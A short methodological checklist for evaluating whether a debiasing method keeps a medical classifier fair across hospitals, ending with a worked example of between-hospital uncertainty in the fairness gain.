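A study that claims a debiasing method keeps a classifier fair at new hospitals should do at least the following:

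1. **Train an ordinary baseline.** Give it the same data, network and number of search runs as the debiased classifier. Without it, nobody can tell whether a small target gap comes from the method or from the target.
2. **Fix the choices in advance.** Before anyone sees the target data, write down the subgroups, the fairness measure, the threshold and the largest acceptable gap. Use one rule to select both classifiers, since the rule alone can create an apparent gain.
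3. **Test at several hospitals and report each one separately.** Merging them can turn a difference between hospitals into a difference between subgroups.
4. **Report each subgroup's false-negative and false-positive rates with intervals.** The gap alone doesn't reveal whether every subgroup got worse. To calculate the intervals, resample patients and not images.
5. **Report calibration by group.** Use samples of equal size, or a measure that doesn't penalize small subgroups.
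6. **Measure attributes that the method did not target, and their combinations.** A classifier debiased for sex needs a test by age, and by race where the records allow it.
7. **Check the labels.** Have specialists review a sample from each subgroup at each hospital, and describe how patients entered the dataset and who recorded their attributes.

Suppose a study follows these steps at five hospitals, and debiasing shrinks the gap by 4, 3, 5, −2 and 0 points. The average gain is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 5.6. The 95% interval for the gain at a sixth hospital is wider, from about −7 to 11 points, if gains across hospitals follow a normal distribution and these five are typical. Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would narrow this wider interval only to the extent that the differences between their results are due to chance, so the study would need more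 hospitals.
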